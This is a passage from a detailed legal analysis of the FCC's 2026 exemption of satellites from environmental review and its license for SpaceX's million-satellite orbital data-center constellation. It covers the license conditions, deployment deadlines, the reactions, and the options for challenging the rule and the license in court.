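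The FCC's reasoning is least convincing on falling debris. It found no causal connection between its debris rules and anything in the United States. Yet those rules require an applicant to disclose whether pieces of a satellite are likely to survive an uncontrolled re-entry, and to keep the risk of a casualty on the ground below 1 in 10,000. In a footnote on that rule, the agency noted that the United States covers 1.867 percent of the Earth's surface. If 200,000 satellites a year came down at random, about 3,700 would do so over the United States. The real number would be above zero, but would depend on the satellites' orbits and on how well SpaceX aimed them.

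The FCC kept environmental review for tall towers partly because registering them implements "exclusive federal sovereignty over airspace." No treaty fixes the height at which a country's airspace ends, but the usual proposals are between 80 and 100 km. Most of a satellite vaporizes below that, so under any of these proposals, a satellite that burns up over Kansas does so in US airspace.

The objections differ in how well they survive this first reason:

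| Effect | How it reaches the United States | Does the "outside" argument hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in orbit | Indirectly, through lost services | Probably |
| Ozone loss and climate effects from re-entry | Through the shared upper atmosphere | Uncertain, and harder to contest since the Mozambique ruling |
| Surviving fragments | By landing on US soil or in US waters | Probably not, though the risk from one satellite is tiny |
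| Reflected light | Directly, to anyone under the satellites | Probably not |

The FCC's other reason was that it has too little control over the satellites. It assigns frequencies and specifies an orbit and some technical details, but the company designs the satellite, runs it and carries out its own disposal plan. The agency added that many of the complaints concern a satellite's physical shape, which it does not regulate.

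The FCC's decision on towers shows how flexible this reason is. A company must register with the FCC any tower that is more than 200 feet tall or near an airport. PEER argued that this gave the agency enough control over such a tower, because nobody could build it without registering. The FCC kept those towers under review, citing its power to require paint and lights and to have a dangerous tower taken down. They can therefore still need an environmental assessment, while even a million satellites cannot. Yet the FCC has at least as much power over a satellite, since it approves the orbit, the number of satellites and the plan for disposing of them.

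Even so, this is the safer argument for the FCC. In defining a major federal action, Congress gave the agency the task of determining whether an action is subject to substantial federal control, so a judge who disagreed with the FCC's answer could still find it reasonable. A judge would owe no such deference to the agency's reading of "entirely," because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts decide for themselves what a statute means.

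The FCC also gave some lesser reasons in the draft. It noted that it had never done a NEPA study of its debris rules or treated interference with radio astronomy as an environmental matter, but neither fact shows that the law exempts the agency from review. It also wrote that some activities, such as making medicines in orbit, would fall under the exclusion for private projects with little or no federal money. It deferred to the FAA on launches and re-entries, but the FAA does not license the burn-up of satellites, so after September 30 neither agency has to study the effects.

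### The case of the small antennas

The FCC had tried something similar in 2018, when it exempted small cells, the compact antennas that carry 5G service, from environmental and historic review. Companies expected to install hundreds of thousands of them. Several tribes and an environmental group sued, and in *United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians v. FCC* (2019) the appeals court in Washington struck the exemption down.

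The judges objected to the FCC's explanation, which emphasized how small each antenna was without dealing seriously with how many there would be or how many would need new construction. The FCC had also paid too little attention to what review had achieved. SpaceX quoted this case in March, but only for a remark that a categorical exclusion is "one type of NEPA review" and not an exemption from it, which supported the company's fallback argument. The 2026 rule goes further than a categorical exclusion, because an exclusion at least came with a procedure for exceptions.

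The precedent does not fit satellites exactly. In 2018 the FCC relied on its judgment that reviewing small cells would not serve the public interest, and the court did not rule on the other objections to ending review. The 2026 rule rests on definitions that Congress added later. If a court accepts the FCC's reading of those definitions, the law does not require a study, and the agency does not need to weigh the benefits of one.

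An agency's duty to consider the scale of what it exempts still applies here. By September the FCC had applications on file for more than 1.1 million satellites. The draft's discussion of space operations contains no estimate of their combined effect and does not mention data centers.

### What remains under review

Several safeguards survive, though most have little to do with satellites:

- Towers that need FCC registration stay under NEPA. Their owners must now certify that none of the listed special circumstances applies and keep the supporting records for six years. Towers over 450 feet still need an assessment.
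- Limits on human exposure to radio energy apply to every licensee, whether or not NEPA covers the project.
- The rules on orbital debris continue to apply to satellites.
- Review of historic sites continues under a separate law, although the FCC asked for comments on narrowing that as well.

The rule ends environmental review of ground stations, the antennas that communicate with satellites, except those tall enough or close enough to an airport to need registration. The FCC reasoned that it does not require companies to build ground stations or tell them where to build.

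The Endangered Species Act is more promising for the opponents. It separately requires agencies to consult wildlife officials about actions they authorize, and the FCC accepted in the draft that this duty is not limited to major federal actions. In March, PEER asked the FCC to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about threatened species and migratory birds, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration about marine life. The new rule does not rule out such consultation. But consultation would cover only listed species and their habitat, so it could not replace a study of effects on the ozone layer or the view of the stars. The evidence that satellite glow would harm wildlife is also weak.

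### Whether the rule answers the July petition

The rule effectively rules out the exception the petitioners requested under section 1.1307(c). The FCC kept that section but limited it to major federal actions, which no longer include satellites. It also deleted section 1.1307(d), which had let its staff require an assessment without a petition.

In explaining the exemption for space, the FCC responded to comments from the 2025 rulemaking, including DarkSky's, but did not discuss the July petition or its evidence. It did not address whether a million satellites might thin the ozone layer or how many of them would be visible from the ground. A large part of the appeal of such a rule is that an agency that believes a law does not apply does not have to answer those questions.

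The draft would also make a joint review difficult if NEPA ever applied to satellites again, because the FCC struck the word "cumulatively" from its exclusion. The state attorneys general objected that combined effects are still foreseeable effects of a decision. The FCC replied that the attorneys general were relying on guidance from 1997, and that after *Seven County* it needed to consider only the project at hand, against the existing condition of the environment.

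Under that method, the FCC's review of Starcloud's 88,000 satellites would account for satellites already in orbit but leave out the million that SpaceX had permission to launch later. But the Supreme Court's older decision in *Kleppe* supports considering the combined effects of proposals, at least when they are related and pending at the same time, and *Seven County* did not overrule it.

The FCC also rejected a proposal for joint reviews. NATE, a trade group for companies that build and maintain towers, had suggested "programmatic or batch" reviews to speed up approval of many similar antennas. The agency answered that too few of its actions would still need review to justify creating the procedure.

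### Reactions to the rule

Business groups welcomed the decision. In its *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order* (Neal, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce argued that extending NEPA beyond the FCC's communications role would delay an industry that matters for jobs and national security. Neal stressed that the order "does not eliminate oversight," because the rules on radio exposure, tower registration and debris remain. That is accurate, but none of those rules limits how bright a satellite may be or how much metal it may leave in the stratosphere.

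ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, said the FCC had freed the industry from "dubious and drawn-out reviews" and from a law that opponents had weaponized for litigation. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, had described the plan as removing red tape for space projects.

These complaints have some basis for equipment on the ground. The FCC cited a study, submitted by CTIA, which estimated that the old environmental and historic-preservation rules would cost mobile companies $2.2 billion over ten years and delay new equipment by about five months. There is no comparable record for satellites, because the 1986 exclusion had already excused them from environmental study. The exemption prevented a delay that a review of the data centers might have caused, rather than ending one that satellite companies already faced.

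Critics in the rulemaking included the International Astronomical Union and the Royal Astronomical Society, which raised concerns about the effects on astronomy, and Viasat, a SpaceX competitor, which warned about a brighter sky. Dinah Bear, one of the lawyers behind PEER's comments, objected to the FCC's practice of excluding nearly all its actions from environmental review at once. She wrote that this risked "overlooking effects that it has not ever considered." The FCC answered, as it had in 1986, that experience showed its actions had little effect on the environment.

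## The November 2026 license for SpaceX and the challenges still open

The FCC licensed SpaceX's orbital data centers on November 25, 2026, eight weeks after it had exempted satellites from NEPA. The agency's Space Bureau issued the order (DA 26-1273) under its delegated powers, without a vote by the commissioners. This makes the license harder to challenge, because a court normally will not hear an appeal from a staff decision until the commissioners have had a chance to review it.

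The Bureau labeled its order "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part," according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). The Bureau authorized all one million satellites but put off deciding how SpaceX may dispose of some of them.

### What SpaceX may do

The license covers six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km. GeekRadar reports that the Bureau accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two bands below 600 km. The other four start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must apply to modify the license and submit a final debris plan before putting satellites there.

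The 600 km line is sensible, because debris stays in orbit much longer at higher altitudes and astronomers want satellites kept below it. But it may be a long time before the condition restrains SpaceX. Its current launch permits would let it maintain at most about 36,000 satellites. Unless the license limits how many can go in each band, SpaceX could put all of them in the lower two and postpone the debris plan.

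The deferred part concerns SpaceX's request to move some of the higher satellites into long-term disposal orbits around the Earth, or into orbit around the Sun, instead of having them re-enter within the usual five years. SpaceX must now justify any such alternative before it launches those satellites.

The radio conditions are the strictest. SpaceX may use 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz to receive signals from the satellites and 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz to send commands to them, but only when the laser links fail. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must coordinate with present and future satellite operators in those bands, accept interference from them, and stop transmitting at once if it causes them documented harm.

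SpaceX must also report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often it acted to avoid a close approach. The re-entry counts will be useful to atmospheric scientists, especially if SpaceX also publishes the satellites' mass and materials.

The license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working. If SpaceX does so in 2027, the license will expire in 2042, only two years after the deadline for completing the fleet. If SpaceX waits until the last permitted day, the license will expire in 2048.

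### The deadlines

SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines, which usually required half the satellites in a constellation like this within six years and the rest within nine. The Bureau instead gave SpaceX seven years to deploy one satellite and 14 to deploy the whole fleet. These deadlines match the ones that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, adopted for large constellations in 2019.

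The last two columns of the table assume that each satellite lasts five years, so SpaceX must have launched any satellite still operating at a deadline within the previous five years. They also assume that each Starship flight carries 30 to 50 satellites.

| Deadline | Satellites working | Satellites launched per year | Starship flights per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
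| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 400 to 670 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 to 3,300 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 4,000 to 6,700 |

SpaceX expects to start launching in 2027, so it should meet the 2033 deadline easily. The 2035 deadline is much harder to meet, because regulators have cleared about 145 Starship launches a year and it requires roughly three to five times as many.

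Under SpaceX's 2022 Starlink license, the FCC could respond to a missed deadline by cutting the authorization to the number of satellites then in use. If it did the same here, a license for a million satellites could shrink to a few tens of thousands in 2035. The FCC can also extend or waive a deadline, so this is not a reliable environmental safeguard.

The license's deadlines may discourage caution. In March, SpaceX offered to deploy in phases so that it could measure the effects on the atmosphere before expanding. But to meet the deadlines, it would have to add 400,000 satellites in the three years after 2035 and another 500,000 in the next two, while also replacing old ones. If it paused during those years to study ozone, it could lose the right to launch the rest.

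### How the conditions compare with the petitioners' proposals

The July petitioners had listed conditions for the FCC to study and possibly impose. Few of them appear in published accounts of the license.

| Subject | What the petitioners proposed | What the license does, by published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Magnitude 7 or fainter | No limit reported |
| Removal of old satellites | Within two years | Re-entry within five years, with exceptions deferred |
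| Licensing in stages | A new decision before each batch | All one million authorized, with a further decision on debris above 600 km |
| Unintended radio noise | Enforceable limits | Conditions on the backup transmissions, none reported on leaked noise |
| Disposal method | A comparison of the effects on light, air and collisions | SpaceX must justify any alternative to re-entry |
| Financial responsibility | Insurance or a bond against collisions | No bond |

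The conditions on radio, debris, deadlines and reporting are binding. SpaceX's promises to develop new dimming techniques, write infrared guidelines and schedule some re-entries for scientists appear to remain voluntary. The FCC has been stricter before, when it required Starlink to coordinate with the National Science Foundation.

The FCC's traditional satellite bond, whose absence Canales stresses, would have done little for the environment. It guaranteed that a company would build the satellite system it had reserved frequencies for, and was worth at most $5 million. The petitioners wanted money set aside for collisions, a different kind of protection.

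The 600 km rule is the part of the license closest to the petitioners' idea of approval in stages. The FCC must make another decision, and the public can object again, before satellites go where debris lasts longest. But that decision will be about debris, and published accounts mention no point at which the FCC would review brightness or pollution before allowing more satellites.

### Astronomy and the environment as somebody else's business

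The Bureau dealt with most of the environmental objections by ruling that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside the FCC's jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The environmental part of that ruling follows from the September rule, but the astronomy part is more surprising because the FCC does not need NEPA to consider effects on telescopes. The Communications Act separately requires it to decide whether a license serves the public interest.

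The FCC had acted on that duty before. In 2022 it approved only a quarter of the Starlink satellites that SpaceX wanted and attached conditions on brightness. In April 2026 it counted AST & Science's efforts to limit light pollution in that company's favor. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a Supreme Court case about broadcast indecency, an agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, and a court would look for that explanation in the order.

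The Bureau also wrote that Starmind could attract investment and support American leadership in AI, neither of which has much to do with radio interference. If the FCC counts leadership in AI as part of the public interest, it needs to explain why it leaves out damage to federally funded observatories.

The FCC could defend itself by citing *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that "public interest" in a regulatory law refers to that law's own purposes, not to the general welfare. The Communications Act is about communications and does not mention the night sky. But it does not mention AI either, so this defense would also weaken the FCC's reasons for granting the license.

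No ruling on the July petition has been reported. The petitioners had asked for a pause in licensing, so granting SpaceX's license had the same effect as refusing that request in SpaceX's case. Their request for a study of the other constellations may still be open, but after September there is little doubt that the FCC would refuse it.

### Reactions

FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced the decision, calling it "a historic first" that "opens a bold new frontier" for the computing that American AI needs. Elon Musk replied that Starmind would be a "great asset to America and the world," according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* (2026). SpaceX's shares rose 1.3 percent that day, while the Nasdaq-100 fell 0.6 percent.

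The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed." It argued mainly that the FCC has to consider optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency can. That is a fair description of American law, since the FAA licenses rockets and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses private satellites that observe the Earth, but neither agency regulates how bright a satellite is.

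Jan Hasselman of Earthjustice accused the FCC of ignoring the law and of trying to "mask the fact with a holiday filing," Common Dreams reported. Tim Whitehouse, PEER's director, called the approval reckless. The timing complaint is weaker than the legal one, since Carr publicized the decision the same day and newspapers covered it widely. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) collects some of that coverage, including a largely non-environmental concern about how many satellites Musk controls. He already controls about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to *The Independent*, and Starmind could raise his share to nearly all of them.

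Amazon and Viasat, the two commercial opponents, had objected mainly to interference, crowding and debris. Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite internet business, had asked the FCC in March to deny the application. News reports of the license repeated these objections and carried no new statements from either company. The license partly met their objections. Its strict interference conditions directly protect Amazon's internet satellites, which use the same radio bands as Starmind's backup links. On debris, SpaceX now needs another approval for the higher orbits, a stricter condition than it had requested but weaker than Amazon wanted.

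### The other applications

At the end of November, SpaceX still had the only licensed American data-center constellation. The FCC said it was reviewing the other applications and would decide them under its regular procedures. Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space were still waiting, with no decision dates announced. Carr's announcement mentioned Starmind's "competitor constellations" as though he expected them to fly too.

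The Starmind order is a guide to how the FCC may treat Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space. The September rule exempts all three from environmental study, and if the Bureau also repeats its ruling on astronomy, their opponents will be left mostly with objections about debris and radio. Debris could still be a problem for the applicants. NASA said that Starcloud and Blue Origin had left out important safety information, and the Secure World Foundation made a similar criticism of Cowboy Space. Starcloud and Cowboy Space also asked only for orbits at 600 km and above, where the Bureau wanted more detail even from SpaceX, which has a far longer record as an operator.

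### Asking the FCC to reverse itself

*Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that by December 7, opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the license. The law allows several kinds of challenge, with different deadlines.

| Route | What it challenges | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition for reconsideration | The November license | Space Bureau | December 28, 2026 |
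| Application for review | The November license | The commissioners | December 28, 2026, or 30 days after the Bureau rules on reconsideration |
| Appeal | The commissioners' ruling on the license | D.C. Circuit | 30 days after that ruling |
| Petition for review | The September rule | D.C. Circuit or the challenger's home circuit | 60 days after publication in the *Federal Register* |
| Petition to compel an answer | Silence on the July petition | D.C. Circuit | None |

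Opponents of a staff decision have 30 days to ask for reconsideration or review. The thirtieth day after November 25 is Christmas, a Friday, so the deadline moves to Monday, December 28.

A request for reconsideration goes back to the Space Bureau and is mainly useful for presenting new evidence, such as a study that came out too late for the Bureau to consider. The commissioners will not rule on facts or arguments that their staff had no chance to address, so it mattered that the petitioners asked the FCC in July to put their document in the record of every application. If the FCC did so, the petitioners can rely on its evidence about spacecraft metals and ozone. Opponents kept adding to SpaceX's file well after July. In September, for example, the Center for Space Environmentalism answered one of the company's later submissions in its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026).

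The Communications Act requires opponents to apply to the commissioners for review before they can appeal in court a decision that staff made under delegated powers. Under FCC rules, one ground for review is that a case raises a question of law or policy the commissioners have not resolved. The SpaceX license ought to qualify on that ground, since the FCC's chairman calls it a historic first.

In August, the same groups also petitioned the full FCC to overturn its approval of Reflect Orbital's mirror satellite (SatNews, *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval of Reflect Orbital’s Space-Mirror*, 2026). That approval also came from the Bureau, despite a formal objection from the American Astronomical Society.

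The commissioners are unlikely to cancel the Starmind license, because they wrote the September rule and their chairman celebrated the Bureau's decision. Applying for their review opens the way to a court, but they have no deadline for answering, and the license meanwhile stays in force unless they or a court suspend it. SpaceX could be launching before any judge hears an argument. Opponents of the 2022 Starlink license could appeal directly because the commissioners had issued it themselves, and even then the court took until July 2024 to rule.

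### Going to court over the September rule

The September rule is easier to challenge in one respect. Because the commissioners adopted it, a challenger who took part in the rulemaking can go straight to a court of appeals. That includes DarkSky, as well as the 17 states and the District of Columbia whose attorneys general opposed the plan.

The 60 days start when the government publishes the rule in its official journal, the *Federal Register*. This can happen weeks after a vote. A rule published in mid-October, for example, would be open to challenge until mid-December.

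Challengers also have some choice of court. Appeals over satellite licenses go only to the D.C. Circuit, but a group can challenge an FCC rule in the circuit where it has its main office. DarkSky's main office is in Tucson, Arizona, in the Ninth Circuit, and the petitioners had cited that court's earlier decisions on joint environmental reviews. But if groups file quickly in different circuits, a lottery decides which court hears all the cases.

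The rule matters more than the license to anyone who wants an environmental study. While the rule stands, the FCC can cite it against every NEPA objection to every constellation. If a court struck it down, the Bureau would lose its simplest reason for licensing SpaceX without a study, and the other three applicants, still unlicensed, would face the question of whether they need one.

Opponents who miss the 60-day deadline could still challenge the substance of the September rule when appealing the Starmind license, but only after the commissioners have acted on their application for review. Since *Functional Music v. FCC* (1958), the D.C. Circuit has let people bring such challenges when an agency applies an old rule to them.

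### Forcing an answer to the July petition

If the FCC leaves the July petition unanswered, the petitioners can ask the D.C. Circuit to order a reply. Under the test from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), judges consider how long the agency has taken, whether Congress set a timetable, whether health and welfare are at stake, and what other work the agency would have to put aside. There is no fixed time limit. The court has said that a reasonable time is usually weeks or months, not years, but it tends to step in only after long delays.

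Five months is probably too short a wait for a court to order the FCC to act. The bird groups waited more than two and a half years before asking a court for a similar order on communications towers. The petitioners can argue that their case is more urgent, because the FCC has already issued one of the licenses they asked it to hold back.

If the petitioners won, the FCC would only have to answer their petition. It could deny the petition in a few paragraphs citing the September rule, but it would have to give reasons, which the petitioners could then challenge in court.

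### Who would be allowed to sue

DarkSky has an advantage in showing standing because the D.C. Circuit accepted harm to stargazers as sufficient for standing in 2024. DarkSky would need members who can describe what they will lose because of Starmind in particular.

Timing may be the difficulty, because an injury must be happening already or be about to happen, and the license does not require a working satellite until 2033. SpaceX could argue that nobody knows when its satellites will become numerous enough to spoil anyone's view. Its opponents would point to the company's plan to start launching in 2027 and to simulations in which even a small fraction of the fleet damages observations. An astronomer who uses the Rubin Observatory could probably show harm sooner than a camper could.

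Harm to the ozone layer would be a poor basis for standing, since everyone would share the harm and nobody can yet say how large it will be. But opponents who have standing for another reason may still be able to raise it. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Jewell* (2013), a case about coal leases in Wyoming, the D.C. Circuit let people harmed by local pollution also argue that the government had neglected climate change. The leases caused their injury, and cancelling the leases would have cured it whichever flaw the court found. By the same reasoning, a stargazer with standing because of the satellites' light could also argue that the FCC should have studied metal in the stratosphere.

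Amazon and Viasat cannot base a NEPA claim on commercial injuries, as Viasat learned in 2022, but as competitors they can challenge a license under the Communications Act. Dish, a satellite television company, did that in the case that DarkSky lost in 2024, arguing that the FCC had ignored evidence that Starlink would exceed international interference limits. Courthouse News reported that Dish also lost. Amazon would find interference hard to argue, because SpaceX must stop any transmission that causes documented harm. It would have a stronger argument about debris, because the Bureau authorized a million satellites before SpaceX had a final plan for disposing of satellites in most of the types of orbit it asked to use.

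A court victory for the challengers might not stop the satellites. Judges can send a decision back to an agency and leave it in force in the meantime, and in *Seven County* the Supreme Court wrote that a flawed study does not always require a court to cancel a project's approval. The FCC did no study, which is a more serious failing if NEPA applies. Even so, a court would be more willing to suspend permission for satellites not yet launched than to order SpaceX to bring down working ones.

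### Congress and other governments

Congress could settle most of this by saying whether NEPA covers satellites, or by giving an agency the power to limit their brightness. But it has been trying for nearly a decade to pass a comprehensive commercial space law, according to *Bringing Order to Orbit*, a legal analysis published on Mondaq. No bill aimed at the Starmind license had been reported by early December.

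Congress could also cancel the September rule more quickly through the Congressional Review Act, which lets both houses overturn a recent regulation by simple majority, without a filibuster in the Senate. Because the rule came so late in the year, the period for doing so restarts when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Cancelling the rule would also stop the FCC from adopting a similar one without new legislation. But President Trump, who ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews in the first place, could veto the resolution. The act does not cover licenses, so cancelling the rule would not affect Starmind's.

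Foreign governments have no vote on an American license, although the satellites would pass over their territory. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the United States must authorize and supervise what its companies do in space, and another country can ask for consultations if it expects harmful interference with its own activities. A 1972 convention makes the launching country pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, regardless of fault, but for damage in orbit the injured country has to prove fault.

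These rules are better suited to damage from a falling fragment than to a brighter sky or a thinner ozone layer, which can't be traced to a single satellite. Governments have used diplomacy over large constellations before. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites, but Starlink kept growing.

Other countries have more influence through their control over access to customers. Starmind would send its results to the ground through Starlink, which needs each country's permission to operate there. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act with rules on debris, light pollution and environmental footprints. The rules would apply to foreign companies that provide space services in Europe, and could require SpaceX to calculate and disclose effects that the FCC chose not to study. They would bind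 SpaceX only as long as the company wanted European business, so a fleet that served only American customers could still fly over Europe every day without following them.
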